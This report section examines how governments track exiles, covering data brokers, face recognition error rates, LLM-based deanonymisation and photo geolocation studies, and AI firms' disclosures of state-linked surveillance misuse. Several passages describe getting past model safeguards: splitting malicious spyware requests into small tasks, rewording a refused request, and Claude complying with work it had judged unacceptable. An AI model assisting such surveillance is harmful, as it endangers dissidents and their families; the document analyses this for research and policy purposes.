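The evidence on Saudi Arabia and the other customers shows only that they acquired Webloc. No published source shows anyone using it to follow an exile. The evidence on Vietnam is weaker. It consists of a local reseller and a document setting out technical requirements, which the Citizen Lab treats as a reason for more research and not as proof of a purchase. The nearest thing to evidence of political targeting concerns Cobwebs' other work. In 2021 Meta banned the company from its platforms and said that its customers had often targeted activists and opposition politicians in Hong Kong and Mexico, using fake accounts to win people's trust. Cobwebs called Meta's report false.

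Penlink says that Webloc now contains only location data tied to device identifiers, from providers that obtain users' consent, and that customers use its products to find kidnapped children and fight trafficking. Some customers surely do, but outsiders can hardly check how the others use them. The Citizen Lab sent 96 freedom of information requests to European public bodies. None confirmed using Webloc, and 39 British police forces refused to say whether they did. People whose movements an agency has looked up do not get a warning like the ones Apple sends about spyware. The lack of a documented case of an exile being tracked this way is therefore only weak evidence that it has not happened.

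The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) describes how an advertising company, Discover-Tech, helped spyware vendors track phones and infect them.

### Databases and private investigators

A government can also find an exile without any data from a phone. American companies compile people-search databases from property deeds, court files, voter rolls and customer records, and sell current and past addresses, phone numbers and the names of likely relatives. Some sell to anyone with a credit card. More detailed databases include personal details from credit bureaus and are open only to approved users, such as lawyers, debt collectors and licensed private investigators. A foreign intelligence service would struggle to get approval, but it can hire an investigator who already has it. Investigators can also watch a house and report who comes and goes.

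Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant, was working as a private investigator when he took on such a job. His target was a New Jersey resident whom China accused of corruption and wanted back under Operation Fox Hunt, its campaign to bring home alleged criminals. Others in the scheme sent Facebook messages and left a threatening note on the man's door (Peltz, *Ex-NYPD officer sentenced to 18 months after conviction for helping China*). ArcaMax reported that they also forced the man's elderly father to fly to the United States.

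In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted McMahon of stalking across state lines and of working for China without telling the US attorney general, but acquitted him of a conspiracy charge, according to FBC News' *Ex New York police sergeant sentenced to prison* (2025). In April 2025 the judge sentenced him to 18 months. He had moved from prison to a halfway house when President Trump pardoned him that November.

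McMahon has always said that he was deceived. The Republic's *Trump pardons ex-NYPD officer who was convicted of helping China* reports that he was told he was working for a Chinese construction company, and that a White House official cited this explanation for the pardon. Jaramillo and Waldenberg's *Trump approves pardon for former NYPD officer convicted in Chinese government scheme* reports that the White House also mentioned his police record and what it called "issues" with the trial. The dispute is about what McMahon knew. His own lawyer blamed the Chinese government for victimising him, so even the defence accepted that China was behind the job. Whether or not the verdict was right, the case is solid evidence that a state used an American investigator against a person it wanted back.

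Iran appears to have used the same approach against Masih Alinejad, an Iranian journalist and women's rights campaigner in New York. In an indictment made public in July 2021, US prosecutors accused an Iranian intelligence official and three others of plotting to kidnap her. The prosecutors said the network hired private investigators in 2020 and 2021 to photograph and film her and her household in Brooklyn, and bought access to a live video feed of her home. The network allegedly lied to the investigators about who it was and why it wanted the pictures. The four men were in Iran and have not stood trial, so these remain allegations.

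In both cases the watching took place on American soil, and the clients abroad needed only addresses, pictures and reports.

### Rules on selling personal data abroad

The United States long had no general law against selling Americans' personal data to foreign buyers. The broadest rule now is a Justice Department regulation that took effect in April 2025. It bars American companies and individuals from knowingly selling bulk sensitive data about people in the United States, or access to such data, to six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) or to buyers tied to them. Sales to other foreign buyers are legal only if the contract forbids the buyer to pass the data on to any of the six.

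The rule defines "bulk" by number. For precise location data, it covers sales involving more than 1,000 US devices within 12 months, and for ordinary personal identifiers, such as names linked to phone numbers, sales involving more than 100,000 people. These thresholds suit the danger the department had in mind, a hostile state building files on the whole population, but are poorly suited to transnational repression, because the purchase of one dissident's address falls far below them.

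The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which Congress passed in 2024, fills part of this gap. It forbids data brokers to sell sensitive data about anyone living in the United States, including their precise location, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The ban applies to any quantity of data.

The bigger problem is that only three of the ten governments behind most of the incidents in Freedom House's database (China, Russia and Iran) are on either list. Turkey, Tajikistan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are on neither. Under the Justice Department's rule, Penlink could sell Webloc to a Saudi agency if the contract barred the agency from passing the data to the six countries on the rule's list. Both measures also protect only people in the United States, so they do nothing for an exile in Berlin.

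American phone companies face separate limits. According to Bode, Cushing and Masnick in *location data*, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in June 2026 for the Federal Communications Commission in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to their customers' locations. The ruling may discourage operators from selling their own customers' locations, but it does not deal with foreign networks that get locations for free by sending signalling requests.

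European law is stricter on paper. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to share personal data and further safeguards to send it outside the EU. The Citizen Lab thinks it unlikely that apps can lawfully pass on advertising data for government surveillance. The regulation has not stopped the trade, though, and European governments are poorly placed to enforce it when their own agencies are among the customers. The Citizen Lab has urged Hungary's data protection authority to investigate the firms that supply Webloc. The tool's Hungarian users answer to the prime minister's office.

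None of these rules deals well with a buyer who hides behind an intermediary. The 2025 regulation forbids deliberate evasion, but a broker who sells an address to a licensed investigator in New Jersey sees an American customer and a domestic sale. If the investigator has been told that his client is a construction company, he may not know that he is exporting data either.

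## Identifying people from faces, photographs and writing

A government that has a person's name, phone number or device identifier can start looking for them straight away. Sometimes it has less to go on, such as video of a crowd outside its embassy or an anonymous account that publishes leaked documents, and wants to know who was in the crowd or who runs the account.

### From a picture to a ranked list

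Face search software finds the face in a picture and uses a neural network to convert it into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person and dissimilar vectors for photographs of different people. The software compares the new vector with the stored vector of every face in a database, gives each stored face a similarity score, and lists the faces from highest score to lowest.

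Someone always ranks first on that list, even when the person in the picture is not in the database. Operators can therefore set a threshold, a score below which the software reports no match. Raising it reduces false matches, but the software then misses more of the people it should find. An investigator with a single photograph can skip the threshold and check the first fifty faces by eye, but that is impractical for thousands of faces in a crowd.

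The US standards institute NIST tests the leading face recognition products on collections that include police and border photographs. In 2019 it reported that with good portraits and 12 million people in the database, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. The test is harder if the right face must also score above a threshold. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC still missed only 0.15% of people in 2024, at a threshold that produced a false match in one search per thousand. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which came first in most of NIST's latest tests, reported over 40% fewer errors on visa and border pictures than with its 2025 entry.

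Good face search products come from several countries. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* listed the Chinese companies CloudWalk and SenseTime among the category leaders in an earlier round of the test. The export controls on face recognition that campaigners have proposed would therefore do little to stop a buyer willing to buy from a Chinese company.

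NIST's best figures come from photographs of people facing the camera in decent light, whereas marchers turn their heads, wear hats and stand far from the lens. NIST attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. For at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first, but with a score so low that a human had to decide whether the match was real. Ageing is a particular problem in identifying exiles, because their home government's newest picture of them may date from before they left.

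### Why most alerts from a crowd can be wrong

Even very accurate software can raise many false alerts when it scans a crowd, because hardly anyone in the crowd is on a watchlist. Suppose that N people march and W of them are on the list. The software recognises a share h of those W people and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else. The share of alerts that are correct is

(W × h) / (W × h + (N − W) × f)

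If a government looks for 20 people among 10,000 marchers, using software that recognises 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.3% of the others, it will get 18 correct alerts (20 × 0.9) and about 30 false ones (9,980 × 0.003). Only about 38% of the alerts are correct, and the software misses two of the 20. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The rates in its last row are hypothetical.

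| Case | Wanted people in the crowd | Recognised | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 | 90% | 0.3% | 18 | 30 | 38% |
| NEC's 2024 test rates | 20 | 99.85% | 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Fewer wanted people | 2 | 90% | 0.3% | 2 | 30 | 6% |
| Lower threshold | 20 | 95% | 2% | 19 | 200 | 9% |

Police who have to justify an arrest in court cannot safely act on such alerts without further evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, argues that face recognition is too dangerous even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

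A government that does not mind accusing the wrong person can still use these results. The software has reduced 10,000 faces to 48, which one officer can compare with file photographs in an afternoon. If nobody checks, the mistakes do the government little harm. It may well prefer the low threshold in the last row, which finds one more wanted person but produces 170 more false alerts.

False alerts also hurt different people abroad than at home. At home, police stop the marcher who resembles someone on the list. Abroad, they usually cannot stop anyone, so they act against the person whose name came up, who may have been nowhere near the march, or against that person's relatives. The one drawback for the government is that punishing people who stayed away gives others less reason to do so.

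### Face search at home and abroad

The documented uses of face search against protesters are mostly domestic. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026), a paper for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes cameras in Moscow that can follow individuals in real time and deter people from protesting. It also mentions a May 2025 contract worth 5.7 million lira (about $148,000) to supply Istanbul's police with face recognition and related equipment. In the United States, immigration agents in Minnesota used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan the faces of people they encountered and search several government databases, according to *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026).

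Harrison and Wisniak think that governments may also match protest footage and social media pictures against their own databases to find dissidents abroad, but none of their face recognition examples shows a government identifying an exile that way. The closest example is from Turkey, where many Uyghurs live and which they say increasingly cooperates with China, but the Istanbul contract does not show that police searched for Uyghurs. They acknowledge that they do not have examples of AI use for every section of their paper, and their later article, *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (2026), refers to tools that "have been, or could be, deployed".

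Governments could almost certainly use facial recognition to identify exiles at demonstrations. Most hold passport or identity card photographs of their citizens, and they can take video of a protest from news reports or send someone to film it with a phone. The search runs on the government's own computers. An exile who receives a threat after a march usually cannot tell whether software, an informer or a friend's tagged photograph was responsible, so cases are hard to prove.

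### Matching an anonymous account to a name

Finding the person behind an anonymous account used to take skill and time. In a well-known demonstration, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method needed structured data, with titles, scores and dates, but most of what people post is free text. A language model can read hundreds of posts and find that the writer trained as a nurse, moved to Vilnius in 2021, follows a small football club and never uses capital letters. These details may together identify one person, even though thousands of people share each of them.

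In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built a system with four stages. First, a model condenses each account into a short profile. The system then turns the profiles into vectors, much as face search does with faces, and retrieves the closest ones. Next, a stronger model reasons about this shortlist and picks the most likely match, or none. Finally, the system scores or ranks the matches by confidence so that the operator can discard weak ones, as with a face search threshold. The method relies more on what people say than on how they write.

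The researchers needed to know the right answers, so they either took accounts that people had publicly linked and removed the links, or split one person's posts into two profiles. They measured recall, the share of findable people whom the system matched correctly, and precision, the share of its answers that were correct. Several of the tests used Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

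| Task | Scale | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Hacker News account of a named LinkedIn user | 987 people, about 89,000 accounts | 45.1% | 99% |
| The same task with a method adapted from the Netflix attack | 987 people, about 89,000 accounts | 0.1% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 people, 10,000 profiles | about a third | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in a general film forum with those in smaller film forums | 9,781 people | 2.8% | 99% |
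| Name a Hacker News user by searching the web | 338 people | 67% | 90% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment with an AI agent, a model that runs its own searches and decides what to look up next. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. It cost $1 to $4 per profile, so a government could run it on a thousand critics' accounts for at most $4,000, far less than it would pay for spyware.

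People who write more are easier to match. On the film forums, at 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The number of candidates matters less. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 accounts to 55.2% with 89,000, and the researchers roughly estimate 45% with a million.

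General-purpose agents can also do this without a purpose-built system. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 candidates and only two film ratings per person, which they deliberately made inaccurate. GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. They also gave a web-searching Gemini agent 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had published in 2006. The agent named ten of the 40 people, and the researchers could confirm those identities. They had chosen histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so the success rate for ordinary users would probably be lower.

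In another of their tests, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases even though the task was framed as ordinary analysis. A safeguard that looks for requests to unmask someone would not catch such a task.

### How far the identification results carry over

Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures may overstate real-world success. People who put their LinkedIn address on a Hacker News profile were not trying to hide, and may have shared more than a careful exile would. The sites were also largely English-speaking, and the best result depended on LinkedIn, where many activists have no profile. A home government's success rate could be lower for these reasons, or higher because it has other records to compare, such as school, employment and travel files.

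*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence of the gap between how well models identify people in tests and in real material. Wen and Li had a model write 822 invented interviews based on facts about real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, then asked 15 model configurations to name the person behind each one. The five best succeeded 47% to 48% of the time. On 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing names, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

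The two figures are not strictly comparable. Nobody outside Anthropic has the real interviewees' names, so the 43 leave out any correct match that the researchers could not verify. The researchers also used a smaller model for that search. Still, the invented interviews were about people with a public presence online, who are easier to identify than most.

Wrong answers are also dangerous. When a model's search results contained the right person but it did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. For six of the strongest configurations, keeping only the answers that the model marked as highly confident raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. A government could therefore avoid most mistakes by acting only on those answers, but one that does not mind accusing the wrong person could act on every name.

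Here too, if a government compares thousands of hostile accounts with a list of known exiles, most accounts will belong to people who are not on the list, and each could be falsely matched to someone who is. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, a simpler version of their system could still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

They name the surveillance of dissidents as a possible use, but their paper, like those of Ko and colleagues and Wen and Li, measures capability. State-linked operators have used commercial AI models against critics abroad, but this does not show that the operators can unmask accounts at these rates.

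### Working out where a photograph comes from

A picture can show where it was taken even if it contains no face. Models that accept images can work out the location from road markings, shop signs, plants and architecture, as a skilled person would. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) describes how reasoning models can infer a home address or neighbourhood from pictures, including selfies in private settings.

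How accurately AI models can tell where a photograph was taken depends heavily on the kind of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models. The best, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of pictures resembling social media posts within a kilometre of the right spot. About 85% of those pictures contained text, which often helps. GPT-4.1 placed 19% of a worldwide set of Flickr photographs within a kilometre, and only 11.6% of random street views within 100 kilometres.

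*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on another set of Flickr pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% within a kilometre and GPT-6.1 Sol 17.2%. The researchers found that specialised location tools had seemed better partly because they were recognising the photographer. In four of the five test collections, most pictures came from people whose other photographs were in the tools' reference data. When the researchers removed those photographs, the accuracy of one tool, GeoRanker, fell to 12.1%, compared with 25.1% when they removed the same number at random.

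This is a flaw in a benchmark, but it could help someone who is pursuing one person. A government that has collected an exile's earlier posts and knows where some of them come from has the kind of reference data that made these tools look good. It can also try several pictures. If a model has a 24% chance of placing each of five unrelated photographs within a kilometre of where it was taken, it has about a 75% chance of placing at least one that closely. The government would not know which estimate was right, although several close together would be a strong hint.

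General-purpose models are much better at identifying the city in an image than the street. In *GeoAgent* (2026), which lets models look around street scenes, Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right city 50.1% of the time, with a median error of five kilometres. A government could use such a model to learn which city an exile has moved to, but not the exile's address.

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with finalists of the world championship in GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street images. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points against 4,770 for the better player in each round, equivalent to errors of about 207 and 70 kilometres. The comparison is rough because players had one minute and a map, while models had up to 40 steps and no map. Nearly half of the models' attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the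 model ran out of steps or declined to guess. A user who insisted on an answer would probably get better results. Street View covers most of western Europe and North America, where many exiles live, but has little coverage of mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, so the benchmark provides little evidence about photographs from those places.

GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 photo location tests in June 2025. A ChatGPT model came first, but Google Lens, an older image search tool, beat most of the other AI models. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* found that once a model had the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong as well.

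### Masks, blurring and rewriting

Protesters can cover their faces, although masks also make it harder for police to identify offenders. *Masking protest* (Sampson, 2026) discusses the resulting questions of identity and accountability. People who post pictures can blur the faces in them. A heavy blur or a solid block removes what the software measures, but a light blur may leave enough to match. These edits protect only that copy of the picture, and many others at a demonstration are filming, possibly including someone from the embassy. Blurring a face also leaves the street behind it visible.

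Several research groups have tried to hide the location instead. *GeoShield* (2025) makes small changes to an image that mislead the models, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses an image-generating model to edit the picture. *Not Where You Think* (2026) uses a reasoning model's own abilities to find and reduce the clues to the location. Success in these tests is hard to rely on for long, because a picture may stay online for years and its owner cannot know which model a government will eventually use on it.

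Removing names from text gives little protection. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their invented interviews, choosing only those in which at least one model had identified the person. Masking names and similar details lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing personal details with plausible false ones worked better, lowering accuracy to 34.2%, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Exiles who need readers to trust their accounts can hardly use this defence.

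Telling the models to respect privacy reduced accuracy the most, to 21.6%, but a government would have no reason to give that instruction. Two of the five best configurations ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads of users' posts and that AI companies monitor for misuse. They are pessimistic about monitoring because their method splits the task into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks like ordinary use.

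## Language models as surveillance analysts and engineers

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can see what their customers ask for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published accounts of state-linked users who wanted help with surveillance. These accounts describe how operators used the software, while tests of face search and deanonymisation measure its capabilities. Outsiders cannot read the conversations, so they have to take much of the companies' analysis on trust.

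### Proposals for Chinese clients

In February 2025 OpenAI disclosed that users had tried to design an AI tool for monitoring social media, which they claimed was for the Chinese security forces. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described more cases that October. One user, possibly in China, wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for ethnic, religious and political content and what the user considered extremist speech. The client was supposedly a government body. Another user, probably connected to a government entity, asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China, were travelling.

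In both cases, ChatGPT was used only for paperwork. OpenAI did not see its model used for monitoring and could not confirm that a Chinese agency had used either system. The travel system may not have been meant to track people abroad, since its title refers to an "inflow" of people and Chinese police can most easily get booking records inside China.

Other users wanted to know about particular critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question.

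OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar request. Users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, and nothing on how to collect it. The users also produced comments harassing Chinese dissidents. OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

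OpenAI uses such disclosures to argue for "democratic AI", a case it has also made to the US government, so evidence of Chinese misuse suits its argument, but the findings are modest. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the longer report that includes the October cases, the monitoring proposals seemed to come from individuals rather than institutions adopting the technology. Operators of all kinds were mostly fitting AI into work they already did. For example, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to draft phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. Their methods matched those of hackers whose targets include organisations linked to ethnic and political groups critical of the Communist Party. They gained speed and better phrasing but no new ability, and they left implausible contact details in their signatures.

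### Iranian accounts and a vendor's pilot

OpenAI's monitoring cases stop at the planning stage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes several operations that were already running. Its surveillance chapter covers cases that the company shut down between January and July 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, so they don't show how common such use is. The users worked with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most powerful ones.

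Two of the units Anthropic banned were Iranian. The company linked them with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies, partly because they took assignments from senior officials. One unit claimed to keep a database of Iranians' identity records and to have profiled 6,388 people in a single year. It ran a social-network analysis, which maps who interacts with whom, on 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

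A person who spent ten seconds on each tweet would have needed about 430 hours, or eleven working weeks. That comparison probably overstates the model's contribution, because ordinary software has mapped social networks for years without reading any text. But the Iranians also asked Claude to assess opposition sentiment in a large volume of posts, which requires reading them. Anthropic did not report how many of the 39 account holders lived abroad or what happened to them.

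Both units fed data into a central case system named Arman. Each person's file held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab headed "action". The second unit, based in Qom, used Claude to do its programming. Its releases included a browser add-on, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users in bulk. Anthropic describes this unit's purpose as domestic, but data collected from an international social network could easily include emigrants.

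A commercial vendor was behind another system for profiling Iranians. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account whose user, it found, worked for or on behalf of S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean seller of intelligence tools. The user gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25. For each post, Claude returned the writer's likely location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, rural or diaspora), with a confidence rating. The system also sorted diaspora users into supporters and opponents of the government.

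The system produced a briefing in formal Arabic that looked like an official government document, broke down opinion by Gulf nationality and suggested ways to counter unwelcome views. Anthropic inferred that the customers were probably in the Gulf but named none, so the system's purpose is uncertain. A Gulf government could have used it to spy on Iranians, who are another country's citizens, or to prepare transnational repression of its own nationals abroad.

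Anthropic caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages on real targets. Concern about those stages comes from a leaked S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in February 2023. S2T was then advertising fake accounts that could enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collect the member lists, after which customers could move on to phishing and hacking. The user whom Anthropic banned had prepared more than 255 fake accounts, and Claude had written posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. The accounts and posts are consistent with the brochure, but Anthropic could not confirm the remaining steps.

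### Recruiting in Syria without speaking Arabic

The operation against Uyghurs in Syria went furthest, because its operator used Claude to talk to people as well as read about them. The operator worked in Chinese and spoke no Arabic. Other software copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured Chinese-language records, matched identities across platforms and mapped personal networks. It also profiled people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned.

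The operator singled out people who still had family in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. Anthropic pointed out that using those relatives as leverage would require help from the security services inside China.

The operator then tried to recruit informants with access to units of Uyghur fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army and whom China calls terrorists. Over several days Claude rated how approachable the candidates were, drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies and advised the operator on what to do next. It also played the part of an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. The operator offered to pay for reports on the units. The replies show that real people were answering, but Anthropic does not report that any of them became informants.

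Part of this is ordinary espionage, since many governments would try to place informants near an armed group they consider terrorist. Other parts of the operation fit transnational repression better. The operator used Claude to locate Uyghur businesses in Syria and monitored Uyghur journalists abroad. The operator also planned to overwhelm journalists, particularly at the *Uyghur Post*, with mass complaints to platforms and attacks by automated accounts. Anthropic found the plan but did not report that anyone had carried it out.

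Attribution is weakest here. Anthropic described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government because the operation's interests matched those of Chinese state security. It had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor rather than a state security body acting directly. But the operator's other work supports the contractor theory, since it included tenders and brochures offering surveillance platforms to Chinese government bureaus.

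### Dossiers, briefings and a march in Vancouver

Another Chinese operation used Claude to write files on religious figures. Its users gathered material from Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo and from foreign ones such as LinkedIn, Instagram, Facebook and X. Claude translated and summarised the material and filled in set templates. Each template had a place for the target's activities concerning China, scandals and *zhuāshǒu* ("grab handles"), the Communist Party's term for leverage over a person. The files included birth dates, birthplaces and dates of immigration. The users also collected floor plans and structural diagrams of religious buildings.

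Anthropic said it believed the accounts were linked to a Chinese government-aligned operation. It gave no formal confidence level, but one user had told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. The targets included members of the Tibetan administration in exile, people connected with Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China calls an "evil cult"), senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, and leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. Freedom House's definition of transnational repression would exclude the cardinals with no national tie to China, but it would cover Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong practitioners who had emigrated, possibly including a college instructor whom the users profiled.

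Anthropic claims that a unit that once had many teams of analysts is now one office producing thousands of investigations a month. However, the case study gives no earlier staff numbers and describes one operator with four streams of work. If the output really is in the thousands, nobody can be checking it carefully, because even 2,000 files a month would mean about 90 every working day, or one every five minutes for a single reader.

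Anthropic groups three other users together because all appeared to work for or study within China's local security apparatus. A city's cyber police unit monitored mainly domestic public opinion but also followed the X account of "Teacher Li", the dissident Li Ying, who publishes footage of protests in China. A police academy student drew up a list of ten private citizens in China for the authorities to restrain. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents and organisations abroad.

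That bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also asked about venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and for film screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Anthropic regards this as scouting ahead of an operation and calls it the most serious of the three cases. March organisers often publish their routes, so Claude may have saved the bureau only a few minutes. The request still matters because someone who knows the route can photograph the marchers, and the bureau's colleagues could later run the faces through a database at home. Anthropic did not report that the bureau sent anyone to the march.

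The bureau also wrote a manual for its method, including a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. The bureau's daily reports described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces, labels that follow the language of Chinese state security. An official who receives a report may not know that an AI model applied these labels, or that no one had looked at any evidence first.

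In the last of the Chinese cases, Claude read 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, scored them for political sensitivity and rewrote them as briefings for officials. Some briefings recommended action that only a state could take. Anthropic had medium confidence that the user was a contractor with government clients. One person can read 30 articles in a day, so the system is unlikely to have replaced a large staff. Its advantage was producing regular briefings in the right format and prescribed vocabulary with very little human work.

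### A consultant in Mali

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber built Lakana 360, a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic thinks the subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise people by voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. Officers can request a written dossier on any phone number.

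Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain some of these records. Anthropic found that the consultant had designed the platform to get around this requirement and had removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

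Claude designed and programmed the software, and a different language model on the agency's own machines analyzes the intercepted calls and writes the dossiers. A government without enough engineers for such a project would once have had to buy the system, probably from a foreign vendor. The consultant presumably had expertise, but Anthropic considered Claude the main engineering workforce.

AI could not supply access to the networks, however. The intelligence service had that access because the operators are in Mali, and it could not simply order a French or Canadian operator to connect the platform. The platform is therefore a domestic tool, although it would capture the Malian end of a call between an exile and a relative at home.

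An Iranian user with free Claude accounts developed spyware for Windows computers and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. The spyware could record what a victim typed into Telegram. Anthropic saw the user build and test these tools but did not see Claude being used in live attacks. The tools were far less capable than Pegasus, but the user did not need a vendor, a contract or an export licence.

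### Refusals, bans and local models

Claude refused some of what these users wanted, and the pattern is fairly consistent.

| User | What Claude refused | What Claude produced |
|---|---|---|
| Operator targeting Uyghurs in Syria | Several requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas in large numbers | Profiles, recruitment messages, live translation and advice |
| Chinese police academy student (domestic) | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | After a reworded request, guidance naming ten private citizens |
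| Iranian security units (mainly domestic) | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Many of the surveillance programs they wanted |
| Iranian spyware developer (domestic) | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Parts of the same project, less consistently refused once the user split them into small tasks |

Claude was most reliable when the request revealed its purpose. Most surveillance work consists of tasks that look harmless on their own, such as translating, summarising or writing code for a website. Lermen and colleagues expected the same difficulty with deanonymisation. The student's case is worse because Claude recognised the task as unacceptable and then did it anyway. Its output included advice on how to stop people from petitioning the authorities, summon them for coercive talks and monitor their movements. Anthropic also admitted that in one of the three linked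 Chinese cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. The company said it was using these failures to train its models and design new safeguards.

Anthropic banned every account it linked to these operations and shared information with other companies and authorities where the activity went beyond its own service. A ban cuts off further help from Claude, but the user keeps the files, code and manuals Claude has already produced. The Malian platform kept running because it did not depend on Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that it had stopped the consultant's design work but not the system's deployment.

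Banned users can also switch to other models. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports, from an interview with Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, that some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards caused them too much trouble. OpenAI found users who worked with several models at once, including the phishing group, which had looked into automating more of its work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a Chinese strategy it calls "cyber special operations" relies on Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally.

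These reports cover an unusual sample of users. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China, and several of the Chinese users hid their location with VPNs. They were state employees or contractors who sent sensitive material, including the names of targets, to a foreign company that could read it and might report it. More careful security services would run a model on their own computers, where no AI company would see what they did.

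### What AI changes, and whom it affects

Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) interpreted the Anthropic cases in October, in a commentary for the law and policy journal *Just Security* titled *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. The anoni.net community summarised it in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). The researchers see four shifts.

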